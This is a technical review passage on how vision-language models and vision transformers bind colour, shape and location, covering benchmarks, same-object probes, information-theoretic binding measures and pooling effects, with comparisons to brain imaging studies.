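Xu and colleagues also report that 77% to 85% of misbindings took the attribute of an adjacent object, which they see as a sign of competition between neighbours. But most of the groups have only three members, so many of these errors would involve neighbours by chance. In a row of *n* objects, a randomly chosen wrong object is next to the right one with an average probability of 2/*n*, or about 60% for the mixture of group sizes in this benchmark. The reported rates are above this chance level, but by less than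 the raw percentages suggest.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also tested on a version of CompoSET in which it chose between two captions or two images at a time. It passed 42.5% of 200 pairs, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 200 pairs include every type of edit, and many edits change which features are present, so the score does not measure pairing alone. Delisle and Perona also warn against comparing it directly with the scores of the CLIP-type models, which they scored differently.

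### Training on near misses

Models that pair features badly can be trained on "hard negatives", wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. The results with CLIP have been modest. NegCLIP, which was trained on captions with swapped phrases, passes 7.0% of CompoSET pairs, compared with 4.4% for a CLIP model of the same size. *Auto-Comp* (2026) reports that training on swaps improves scores on a test of swaps but barely helps on a second test of binding.

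Chodavarapu studied what question-answering models learn from such training. The study's benchmark, CompHall, has 2,860 questions about positions, colours, counts and parts, each with two hard negatives. For a question such as "What color is the handle in the image?", one wrong option is the colour of another object in the scene. Chodavarapu trained three models on some of the questions and tested them on others, both with the photograph and with a grey image. The study also used questions about spatial relations from an independent benchmark, CV-Bench.

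| Model | CompHall with photograph, before and after | CompHall with grey image, before and after | CV-Bench spatial relations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% → 51.1% | 39.2% → 44.6% | 57.6% → 60.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0% → 59.8% | 39.0% → 42.6% | 62.8% → 85.9% |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2% → 52.6% | 45.9% → 48.8% | 63.8% → 69.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 improved more without the photograph than with it, which means that much of what it learned was to guess from the wording. LLaVA-NeXT did learn something about pictures. Its large gain on CV-Bench came mainly from the spatial questions, since training on those alone raised its score by 24.3 points, while training on all the other types raised it by only 3.3. When the correct answers in training were only ever "left" or "right", it still gained about two-thirds as much as usual on questions about "above" and "below".

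None of this shows better pairing of colours with objects. LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3% on colour questions before training and 72.4% after, and LLaVA-NeXT improved on CompHall mainly in positions and counts. Placing one object to the left of another is a kind of binding, since the model must attach a location to each object, but a model can improve at this without getting better at deciding which object is red.

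### Failures with other causes

A model can get a low score because of how the question is asked. In Campbell and colleagues' study, Gemini Ultra 1.5 correctly named every feature of every shape in 100% of problems, but it was right only 81% of the time when asked about one feature of one shape. A tester who asked only the second question would have concluded that the model often lost track of which features belonged to which shape.

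Fixed answering habits also distort test results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose which of two images matched a CompoSET caption, it was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30% if it came second. In a search task from *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo had to name the quarter of the picture that contained the target, and in one condition it answered "bottom right" 67% of the time. Idefics2 scored 68.5% on the CV-Bench spatial questions with the options in their original order and 59.1% with the order reversed.

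A model can fail a search that requires no binding. Wick asked models whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones, a task that depends on orientation alone. In 100 pictures with no tilted bar, Claude Opus 4.8 falsely reported one 49 times. GPT-5.5 made no errors. If the task had involved two features, those false reports might have been mistaken for illusory conjunctions.

Low resolution is harder to rule out, particularly with closed models whose image processing is secret. Wick blurred crowded pictures until the letters were smears a few pixels wide, and both frontier models still found the red T, so a lack of fine detail can't have been what limited them in that task. We can infer little from this about a smaller model given a photograph.

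The language model may also override what the vision encoder supplied. When a model answers 114 although the boy wrote 110, the encoder may have captured the digits correctly. Sometimes the answer key is wrong instead. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had supplied for the hardest questions in Singla and colleagues' benchmark.

Simple controls can rule out several of these explanations. *Auto-Comp* includes pictures of single objects to check that a model recognises each object and colour on its own. A tester can also reverse the options and ask the same question in several ways. If a model always names the colour of a lone square correctly but consistently gives the circle's colour when a circle appears beside it, the most likely explanation is a failure of pairing. The answers still can't show whether the encoder lost the pairing or the language model failed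 to use it.

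## Reading from a model's activations which image patches belong to one object

Researchers can study a vision encoder without the language model to find out what the encoder itself represents. Much of this work concerns grouping, and a common method is to train a probe to tell whether two image patches belong to the same object.

### The same-object probe

Li and colleagues trained probes of this kind on ADE20K, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They ran each photograph through a vision transformer as 1,369 patches, picked 64 patches at random and saved their tokens from one layer. For each of the 2,016 possible pairs of these 64 patches, the probe received the two tokens, *x* and *y*, and had to output a number near 1 if the patches belonged to the same object and near 0 if they did not.

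The table shows the main types of probe. Each learns weights *W* and a constant *b*. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| Probe | Output | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(*Wx* + *Wy* + *b*) | Adds a weighted sum of one token's entries to the same weighted sum for the other |
| Diagonal quadratic | σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*), with *W* diagonal | Multiplies each entry of *x* by the same entry of *y*, then adds up the weighted products |
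| Full quadratic | σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*) | Converts both tokens into shorter vectors, then multiplies those entry by entry and adds up the products |
| Class-based | Σ *p*(*c*)*q*(*c*) | Estimates the probability of each class *c* for each patch, then the probability that the two classes match |

A linear probe is badly suited to detecting whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose one entry of each patch's token is +1 if the patch is part of a square and −1 if it is part of a circle. The two entries add up to 2 for a pair of square patches, −2 for a pair of circle patches and 0 for a mixed pair. No threshold puts both 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other. Multiplying the entries works, because the product is +1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mixed pair.

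A class-based probe fails when the objects are of the same class. If it assigns each of two patches a 90% probability of "car" and a 10% probability of "truck", its output is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, even if the patches are on different cars. Li and colleagues also tried a version that assigns each patch to an individual object instead of a class.

The full quadratic probe has the same form as an attention score. Attention uses learned matrices to turn the two tokens into a query and a key, which gives the score *x*ᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K*y*. If the probe can extract the grouping from one layer, attention in the next layer could in principle use it directly, but the probe's success doesn't show that the model's own query and key matrices do so.

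### What the probe found

The best result came from DINOv2-Large, a model trained without labels to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image. The full quadratic probe classified 90.2% of patch pairs correctly. Most pairs span two objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe made about 64% fewer errors than that. From the middle layers onwards, the quadratic probe did better than all the others, including the class-based one. In one photograph, it told overlapping deer apart and matched separate visible parts of the same deer.

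Li and colleagues made a harder test from a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it distinguished the individual cars, and in the later layers it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses location to separate similar objects and then discards it. Consistent with this, a probe that predicted each patch's coordinates became noticeably less accurate near the final layers.

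A model must use location, at least in part, to tell identical objects apart. Li and colleagues prove that two identical patches with the same position vector would have the same query, key and value, and so would leave the layer with identical tokens. They also tested an image of four identical cars, subtracting the tokens of one car from the matching tokens of the others. The differences formed three clusters, one for each remaining car, which they take as evidence of object-level representations. But location alone might produce similar clusters, since every patch of a given car is displaced from its counterpart in the subtracted car by the same amount.

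Li and colleagues then looked for signs that the model uses the grouping. In the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights at *r* = 0.16 and 0.20 in the two examples they show, which accounts for only about 3% to 4% of the variation in the weights. They point out that attention has many other functions. Distance could also produce a weak correlation, if neighbouring patches tend both to share an object and to attend to each other.

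In a more direct test, researchers took the part of each layer-18 token that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of the same image. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline the objects. Its score for separating individual objects, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, fell from 35.14 to 31.39 with half shuffling and to 28.19 with full shuffling. The score for labelling regions by category also fell, from 44.14 to 39.20. That task doesn't require telling one car from another, so the shuffled part probably carries more than information about grouping. A useful control would be to shuffle an equally large but unrelated part of the tokens.

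Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing the same part of each token with its average over the patches of the true object. The score for individual objects rose only to 37.02. Shuffling also increased DINO's training loss by about 9%.

Li and colleagues state in the abstract that the grouping signal "actively guides attention". In the limitations section, however, they acknowledge that they assumed the probe cleanly separates binding from other features, and that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

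### Two versions of the comparison between models

Li and colleagues also compared models with different training. A supervised model learned to predict the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The published accuracies are 84.2% for the supervised model, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE. MAE's accuracy is only 3.7 points higher than always answering "different" would give. Li and colleagues conclude that vision transformers acquire grouping through particular kinds of training, rather than automatically from their design.

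An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite order. Its abstract describes binding as reliable in DINO, MAE and CLIP but markedly weaker in ImageNet-supervised models. Both versions give the same accuracy figures but assign them to different models. The lowest, 76.3%, was originally the supervised model's score.

Li and colleagues posted the first version on 28 October 2025 and the revised one on 21 January 2026. They gave no reason in either version for the change in order. They more likely corrected the labels than ran new experiments, which would probably have changed at least some of the figures. The conference proceedings use the later order, but copies of the abstract with each order remain online.

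In each version, Li and colleagues also explain the order they report. In the later one, they suggest that ImageNet labels help because the labels usually name the main object in a photograph, which gives the model useful information about objects. Since Li and colleagues had also explained the opposite result, these explanations deserve little weight until someone tests them separately.

### Distance and category

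A probe can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on large objects. Two patches picked at random from the same object are usually close together, so it can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured accuracy only on pairs from the same object and found that it fell from 97.5% for objects covering two to four patches to 61.6% for those covering 64 or more.

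The main cause was distance, not size. In DINOv3-Large, a successor to DINOv2, the probe gave patches less than three steps apart on the grid a probability of 0.74 of belonging together, whatever the size of the object. For patches 15 to 22 steps apart, the probability was between 0.52 and 0.58. Singal fits the decline with

*P*(same) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*,

where *d* is the distance, λ sets how quickly the probability falls and *c* is the level at which it settles. On COCO, another collection of outlined photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43. The part of the probability that depends on distance therefore halves about every four patches.

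Singal treats the decline as expected, since neighbouring patches have similar features, but takes the floor *c* as evidence that distant patches remain linked. A probability of 0.43 is evidence of a link only if the probe assigns a lower probability to patches that are equally far apart but on different objects.

The probe was also less accurate on patches from two different objects when the objects belonged to the same class, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance or for object size. A simple classifier that used only the similarity between tokens had a gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, so similarity accounts for less than half of the effect.

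Singal concludes that the model's binding signal tends to merge objects of the same class. But the probe's training may partly explain the merging. In a typical photograph, two patches from different classes must belong to different objects, so a probe can reduce its errors by giving extra weight to class. It would then mistake two cars for one object more often than raw similarity predicts, even if the model had no tendency to merge them.

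The probe at first seemed to do better on occluded objects than on fully visible ones, but the difference nearly disappeared when Singal compared objects of similar size. The probe also linked part of a mug, such as its handle, to the whole mug as often as it linked two patches of the mug.

Singal's results for other models agree with the later version of Li and colleagues' paper. Singal reports the AUC, the probability that a random pair of patches from the same object scores higher than a random pair from different objects, so 0.5 is chance. CLIP reached 0.85 and MAE only 0.54. Singal tested only one layer and one type of probe per model in this comparison.

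### How much the probe does itself

The full quadratic probe has a simple form but many weights, so it may do some of the grouping itself. For a model with 1,024 entries per token, the probe's symmetric matrix has about 525,000 separate weights, although training penalises large weights, which encourages the probe to use relatively few combinations of entries.

This probe could add a score for whether two patches show the same kind of thing to a score for how close together they are, computing both by multiplying entries of the two tokens. The total would be high for most pairs on the same object, even if the model had never represented which patches belonged together. Such a probe would do worse on distant patches and tend to confuse neighbouring objects of the same class, as Singal found. Singal repeated the experiment with three kinds of probe, but this doesn't rule out the explanation,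 because all three could learn the same clues from the same pairs.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this problem in language models. They gave every word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which they called a control task. The labels played no part in the model's training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang recommended looking at the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, which they called selectivity. A high score on the real task is weaker evidence about what the model represents if the probe does nearly as well on the control task.

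One could adapt the idea to grouping by laying the object outlines from one photograph over a second and training a probe to tell whether two patches fall inside the same outline. The outlines would be unrelated to the objects in the second photograph, so any success on new pictures would have to come mainly from the patches' locations.

Not all researchers accept control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers measuring how much information a representation holds should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a weaker one will underestimate it. This is reasonable for testing whether the information is present, but it doesn't help determine whether the model has done the grouping, because a strong enough probe could do the grouping itself from raw pixels.

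Li and colleagues also tested a simple baseline, a rule with a single learned threshold that called two patches "same object" if the distance between them was small enough. It was correct about 77.2% of the time, slightly more often than the probe on MAE. They describe the distance as being between tokens but also say that it captures statistics of the dataset, so it isn't clear whether they measured distance in the image. When the DINOv2-Large probe is compared with this rule, its advantage shrinks from 17.6 points to 13.

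In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used scrambled pictures as a control. They trained the same type of quadratic probe on pictures of two identical blobs placed close together, then tested it after rotating or rearranging the blobs' patches to break up the outlines. With MAE, the probe was 99.0% accurate on intact blobs and 87.3% accurate on scrambled ones, compared with 50.1% for always giving the more common answer. The probe therefore kept about three-quarters of its advantage over that baseline without a continuous outline, presumably because cues such as location remained.

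The remaining quarter is evidence that the models use continuous outlines to group patches. Tartaglini and Lepori found attention heads that respond when a curve continues from one patch to the next. An attention head is a unit within a layer that computes its own set of attention weights. Disabling five of these heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones, though the researchers call this result preliminary.

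### Comparing objects of the same kind at the same distance

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a test in which neither category nor distance indicates whether two patches belong to the same object. Both patches in each pair show the same category of object in the same photograph. Pairs from the same object and pairs from different objects are equally common at every relative position. For example, for every pair of patches from one zebra that are three steps apart horizontally and one vertically, the test includes a pair with the same separation from two different zebras. Without this matching, distance alone distinguished same-object pairs from different-object pairs with an AUC of 0.79 on COCO.

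The researchers compared patches using quantities that eight models already compute, without training a probe. They chose the most informative layer and head on one set of photographs and tested them on another. On photographs from Pascal VOC, the similarity between tokens gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63, while the attention weights of the selected heads gave 0.65 to 0.81. Since neither category nor distance could produce these scores, they are stronger evidence of grouping than Li and colleagues' 90.2%, although they look weaker.

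The results also complicate the conclusion about MAE. The table gives results for four kinds of model across the tests, using the later version of Li and colleagues' figures. A dash means the source gives no figure for that model.

| Model | Li and colleagues, mixed pairs (baseline 72.6%) | Singal, mixed pairs (chance 0.5) | Tartaglini and Lepori, identical blobs (baseline 50.1%) | *Objects as Addresses*, attention, same category (chance 0.5) |
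|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | – | 98.7% | 0.795 |
| Supervised | 84.2% | – | 95.5% | 0.648 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.85 | 91.3% | 0.779 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.54 | 99.0% | 0.812 |

MAE is the weakest model in the tests with mixed pairs and the strongest in the other two. Li and colleagues and Singal used "Large" versions of the models for these figures, while the others used smaller "Base" versions. Tokens that clearly indicate an object's category also help a model when many pairs involve different kinds of object, but not when the objects are identical or of the same kind. MAE may therefore be poor at representing object categories in a form the probes can use, but good at distinguishing individual objects. It is too early to conclude that reconstructing hidden patches fails to teach a model to group.

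Studies also disagree about the later layers. Li and colleagues' probe could no longer separate identical cars there, but *Objects as Addresses* reports that attention heads in layer 10 of 12 separated identical zebras in smaller DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. A head computes its queries and keys from the tokens, so the tokens must still have contained information that distinguished the zebras. A quadratic probe could in principle have used that information, since it has the same form as an attention score. Li and colleagues' probe may have failed because most of the pairs it was trained on did not require telling similar objects apart.

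Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues give further evidence that the models encode object information in several places in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*. They found it in the similarities between queries, between keys and between values, and throughout the network's layers. Researchers often use the summary token's attention in the last layer to locate objects, but this was less reliable.

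The attention heads in *Objects as Addresses* seem to group patches by making them attend to a common region. The researchers averaged the positions each patch attended to, weighted by attention, and called the result the patch's address. Different body parts of one person, such as the head and torso, usually had similar addresses, while the same parts of two people had different ones. Address similarity distinguished the people with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for token similarity. When the researchers moved one of two identical zebras, its address moved with it and the other zebra's barely changed.

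In one attention head, changing part of a patch's query made the patch attend to another person in the photograph, whereas an equally large change in other directions had little effect. Later heads, however, still attended more to the original person. The edited part therefore controls where that head attends, but the rest of the network does not use it as a label for the object.

### The pairing of colour and shape

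These experiments are good evidence that vision transformers group patches by object, at least in part, without training on object outlines. The grouping measured with the trained probes is weaker over long distances, and the heads in *Objects as Addresses* group patches largely by location. A model could use such grouping to join features late. To find the colour of a square, it could locate a patch containing one of the square's corners, find other patches in the same group and read their colour.

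A same-object probe cannot show whether a model's activations encode which colour belongs to which shape. If two images differ only in that the shapes have swapped colours, any two patches that belong to the same object in one image also do so in the other. A perfect probe would therefore give the same outputs for both images, and those outputs would not indicate which shape was red. Testing whether the activations contain the pairing requires a probe trained on combinations of colour and shape.

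## Reading from a model's activations which features belong together

To find out whether a model's activations carry the pairing of features, Huang and colleagues measure how much those activations reveal about two lists: the feature code *F*, which records the features in a scene, and the object code *O*, which records the objects. They define the binding information in a representation *Z*, such as one layer's activations, as

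*I*(*O*;*Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*Z*).

*H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about which objects are present before anyone looks at the activations, and *H*(*O*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among *n* equally likely possibilities has log₂ *n* bits.

Knowing the features alone removes some uncertainty about the objects, so Huang and colleagues also calculate *I*(*O*;*Z*) − *I*(*F*;*Z*), the binding information beyond what the features explain.

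A small example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose each picture contains two different objects, chosen from a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. There are six possible pictures, so if all are equally likely, *H*(*O*) is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Suppose also that a model stores only a perfect list of the features present. In four of the six pictures, the objects share a colour or a shape, and the list is enough to identify them. For example, if it contains red, square and circle but no blue, the objects must be a red square and a red circle. In the other two pictures, all four features are present, and the list leaves one bit of uncertainty about how they are paired. This happens a third of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is a third of a bit.

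The feature list therefore holds about 2.25 of the 2.58 bits, or 87% of the "binding information", although it records no pairings. Subtracting the feature information, which is also 2.25 bits, correctly gives zero. After the same subtraction, a model that recorded the objects themselves would score 0.33 bits, the maximum.

### Eight colours and eight shapes

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues used pictures in which the features reveal much less about the objects. Each picture contained 18 non-overlapping objects, using six of eight possible colours and six of eight possible shapes. *H*(*O*) was 39.9 bits and *H*(*F*) was 7.0 bits, so knowing all the features would still leave 82% of the uncertainty about the objects.

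They ran the pictures through DINOv2-Large and trained a separate probe for each possible object to estimate the probability that it was present. Each probe also received the correct answers for the objects earlier in a fixed order, because one object's presence affects the probability of the others. The test pictures used sets of colours and shapes that had not occurred together in training. A probe's average loss, which measures how far its probabilities are from the truth, cannot be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so subtracting the loss from *H*(*O*) gives a lower bound on the binding information.

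| Activations | Probe | Binding information found | Found beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The best probe on the summary token correctly judged whether an object was present about 90% of the time, compared with 72% for always answering "absent". Over 64 possible objects, these errors leave more than half of the uncertainty about which objects are present. With the patch tokens, accuracy rose to about 99%.

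The 0.8% figure makes linear probes look slightly worse than they are. Huang and colleagues subtracted the quadratic probe's estimate of the feature information (5.4 bits) in every row about the summary token, including the linear probe's row. The linear probe recovered only 5.7 bits about the objects, but it also recovered less about the features, 2.6 bits. Subtracting that instead leaves about 3.1 bits, or 9%, still far below the quadratic probe's result.

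A quadratic probe multiplies entries of the summary token together, so it can respond to the combination of red and square. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which the probes for a red square and a red circle had to use the same weights for "red", and likewise for every other colour and shape. This version did only slightly worse, removing 57.7% of the errors that always answering "absent" would make, compared with 63.0% without this constraint. The summary token therefore seems to encode different red objects partly in the same way. Greff and colleagues objected that separate units for every conjunction would lack such a common format.

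### Why raw pixels would score 100%

These percentages describe how much information particular probes extracted, not how much the activations contain. If every object in a picture *X* is visible, the picture determines which objects are present, so *H*(*O*|*X*) is zero and *I*(*O*;*X*) equals *H*(*O*), the full 39.9 bits. The picture also contains all 7.0 bits about the features. Raw pixels therefore score 100% on both versions of the measure, although no processing has paired red with square.

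Low scores need similar caution, because a better probe might find much more than 48.5%. The 39.9 bits would fit into two ordinary 32-bit numbers, and the summary token has 1,024 numbers. Huang and colleagues reasonably assume that their deep network came close to the limit, because it found only slightly more than the much smaller quadratic probe, but that small difference does not prove it.

The measure is therefore informative about a model's representation only when the probe is simple. A useful control would be to train the same probe on the raw pixels of each patch and then on each layer. If its score rose through the network, the layers would be making the pairings easier to decode.

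Small objects could also explain the high score for patch tokens. For each possible object, the probe gives every patch a weight, averages the tokens using those weights, and applies a quadratic formula to the result. When the object was present, the largest weight almost always fell on a patch showing it. The probe finds a place and reads the colour and shape there, which requires little binding if the object fits inside one patch. Each picture contained 18 separate objects, so none can have been very large.

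Larger objects would make a better test. If a probe can read "square" from the token of a patch in the middle of a big red square, the network must have combined colour and shape in that token. This still wouldn't show that a single state represents the whole object.

Huang and colleagues also studied occlusion, using computer-generated scenes of solid objects in four colours and three shapes. As they lowered the camera, objects hid one another more, and the binding information that probes found in DINOv2-Large, beyond information about features, fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Part of this fall may come from the images rather than the model, because if an object is hidden well enough, no model could tell from the pixels which objects are present, or score 100%. In one example from the lowest camera position, a red cube covers almost all of a grey cube.

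For the occlusion test, the researchers joined the summary token to the average of the patch tokens. With the same method, CLIP scored higher than DINOv2-Large on solid objects (68.1% against 61.0%) and on flat coloured shapes (47.7% against 41.8%). DINOv2 grouped patches better than CLIP in Li and colleagues' experiments, so grouping patches well does not guarantee that a pooled vector will preserve the pairing of features. CLIP's score rose to 56.4% when the researchers gave it higher-resolution images of the flat shapes.

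### Finding one object in a crowd

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan tested whether feature pairings disappear when a whole image is compressed into one vector. They used SigLIP, an encoder trained, like CLIP, to match images with text, and left its weights unchanged. Each picture contained one target, a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of the other objects shared the target's colour and some shared its shape, but none shared both. A small classifier had to identify which of the six combinations the target was.

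The researchers gave the classifier four summaries of the same patch tokens. The first two, SigLIP's own summary vector and a plain average, covered the whole image. The third was a weighted average, which they call "foveated" after the part of the eye that sees fine detail. They trained a single query vector to set the weight of each patch, without giving it the target's location, so that the average could concentrate on a few patches. The fourth averaged only the patches that showed the target, using its location, which the researchers supplied.

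They then made matched pairs by swapping the target's colour or shape with another object's, which kept the number of objects of each colour and shape the same. The photographs in the last column come from a separate test with different questions.

| Summary of the image | Target alone | Single pictures, 10–19 other objects | Single pictures, 40 or more | Matched pairs | Photographs, both questions right |
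|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP's summary vector | 100.0% | 61.9% | 42.2% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Average of all patches | 100.0% | 65.7% | 44.8% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Selected patches | 99.6% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Patches at the given location | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 33.0% |
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

On single pictures, the whole-image vectors did much better than guessing even in heavy clutter. The matched pairs show that this success had little to do with pairing features, and it probably came from counting shapes. Each picture had two to four objects with the correct shape, including the target, and one to three with the other target shape. A classifier that chose the more common shape, and guessed when there was a tie, would get the shape right 78% of the time.

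The classifiers' mistakes fit this explanation. Accuracy with the plain average rose by 28.4 percentage points as the number of extra objects with the target's shape increased from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points with more objects of the other shape. Accuracy with selected patches barely changed. Counting fails on matched pairs because their totals are identical.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained the classifiers on ordinary pictures, where counting helps classification. A classifier might therefore have learned to count even if the whole-image vector also contained the pairing. The near-chance scores on matched pairs show what the classifiers learned to use, but don't by themselves prove that the pairing was missing from the vector.

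The 93.5% result is strong evidence that the patch tokens contained what the classifier needed, but they need not have held a distinct code for "red triangle". To find the target, the query vector could give each patch some weight for having a target colour and some for having a target shape, and only the target would get both. The classifier could then read the two features from the selected patches. Each object was about 28 pixels wide and each patch 14, so an object covered only a few patches. For this method to work, the tokens had to hold colour and shape in the same small region.

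Michalkiewicz and colleagues ran another test in which all the objects were black and the target was the only circle or upright triangle. Selected patches again did much better on matched pairs (93.7%) than the whole-image vectors (53.6% and 58.9%, with guessing at 25%). A feature list would be enough to pass this test, since it would contain either "circle" or "triangle", although the researchers present it as a test of binding without colour. The whole-image vectors' errors therefore show that they lose small details when there are many objects, which is a different problem from losing track of which features belong together.

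### How averaging mixes up the objects

To explain the failures without using a classifier, Michalkiewicz and colleagues calculated a nuisance-to-signal ratio from the vectors. The signal is the average squared change in a vector when the target changes and the rest of the picture stays as constant as possible. The nuisance is how much the vector varies when the target stays the same and the other objects change. After putting all the entries on a common scale, they divided the nuisance by the signal. A ratio above 1 means the other objects affect the vector more than the target does.

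For the average of all patches, the ratio rose from about 7 when there were 10 to 19 other objects to about 15 when there were 40 or more. For selected patches, it stayed near 0.3.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the weak signal to dilution. SigLIP divides the picture into 729 patches. If a change to the target affects *M* of them, the average over all patches changes only *M*/729 as much as the affected patches do. For a target that covers nine patches, this fraction is 1/81. The signal uses squared changes, so before the adjustment to a common scale, it is about 1/6,600 of its size in the affected patches.

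Dilution can't fully explain the results for the coloured pictures, because the researchers changed two objects in each. Suppose a token adds a part for colour to a part for shape, so that a red triangle gives *r* + *t* and a blue star gives *b* + *s*. After the two objects swap colours, they give *b* + *t* and *r* + *s*. The total is *r* + *b* + *t* + *s* in both cases, so the average doesn't change, however large the objects are. Averaging discards the pairing that the separate tokens kept by location and leaves only a list of features.

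Averaging the tokens preserves the pairing only if they also contain something specific to the combination, such as a component for "red triangle" in addition to those for "red" and "triangle". SigLIP's tokens may well contain such components, but the high ratio indicates that any effect they had on the average was small compared with the variation from other objects.

For the photographs, the researchers asked two questions about the same picture, such as the colour of the upper animal and the colour of the lower animal, and counted only pairs in which both answers were right. A classifier given only the questions scored 2.3%, and adding a whole-image vector raised this to about 4%. Using the question to select patches gave 17%, which would mean that about 41% of individual answers were right if errors on the two questions were independent. Giving the classifier the location raised the paired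 score only to 33%, partly because many animals and objects have several colours and the photographs' labels are unreliable.

Because the selection used the question, this test measures how well a system could join features late. The higher score is evidence that the patch tokens contain information a system can use to do this, but a system could reach that score without already having a representation of the object.

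### Added and combined features in brains and networks

Brain experiments use the same arithmetic. In *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* (Taylor and Xu, 2022), 12 people in a scanner watched red and green spirals that turned clockwise or anticlockwise. In some blocks, a red clockwise spiral alternated every second with a green anticlockwise one. In the others, the red spiral turned anticlockwise and the green one clockwise. The scans were too slow to separate the two spirals, so the signal from each block was roughly the sum of the responses to both. If a brain area only added a response to colour and a response to direction, both kinds of block would produce the same signal there.

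A classifier could tell the blocks apart from activity in the early visual areas, which suggests that these areas respond to particular combinations of features. But the effect disappeared when the researchers used an earlier study's rule to choose which points in the brain to include. In a second experiment, they replaced the spirals with spiky and curvy patterns and found no reliable sign of combined coding in any area.

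Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, examined five convolutional image-recognition networks, an older type than the vision transformer. They showed each network 50 objects in 12 colours, one object at a time. For each object, they recorded which colours produced similar activations, then compared these patterns of similarity between objects. If a network encodes colour separately from shape, the pattern should be the same for every object. In the first layer the patterns were almost identical, with an average correlation above 0.98. In later layers they differed increasingly between objects, which means that shape had a growing effect on how the network encoded colour.

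This change was much smaller in networks with random weights, so most of it came from learning to recognise objects. It did not depend on natural associations such as yellow bananas, because later layers also combined colour and shape in a network trained on images that had been given the colours and textures of randomly chosen paintings.

The experiments don show that the networks are better at binding than the brain, because Taylor and Xu never showed the networks two objects at once and so did not test whether a network would keep the right colour with the right shape. The brain may also not need a combined code. Taylor and Xu point out that visual areas contain maps of the visual field as well as information about colour and form, so two features at the same point on a map could be paired by their location. They suggest that the parietal cortex might then extract the pairing when a task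 requires it. Patch tokens could work in much the same way, with each token serving as a location.

### Correct pairings behind wrong answers

The whole-image vectors that failed on crowded images can do much better with fewer objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on pictures of two objects. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and one with the colours swapped. It was right only 50% to 58% of the time, depending on the set of pictures. These choices alone would suggest that CLIP stores a list of features.

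They then trained linear probes on CLIP's image vectors, without any captions. For a picture of two solid shapes, a probe predicted the colour of one shape, such as the cube, from eight options. It was right 96% of the time on combinations not seen in training. Probes on the text vectors were right almost every time. In pictures of coloured animals, where neither colour nor animal depended on position, the image probes scored 95%.

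Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes' 96% accuracy with a guessing rate of 12%, but a system with a perfect list of the features in the picture and no pairings would do much better than guessing. It could narrow the answer to the two colours in the picture, or to one if both objects had the same colour, which happened in an eighth of the combinations. It would therefore be right about 56% of the time (1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2), which is still clearly below the probes' accuracy.

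As a control, the researchers trained new encoders only to list the colours present. Probes then found the correct colour 66% of the time from images and 85% from text. The researchers treat these lower scores as evidence that a feature list lacks the pairing. But both scores are above 56%, so these encoders must have kept some information about the pairing even though their training did not require it. The same may be true of CLIP, which can usually match a photograph with its caption by recognising what the photograph contains.

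The image probes' scores fell as pictures became more crowded, from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Huang and colleagues used pictures with 18 objects, so the very low linear score they obtained for DINOv2's summary token is compatible with the probes' success on two objects. The two studies also used different models.

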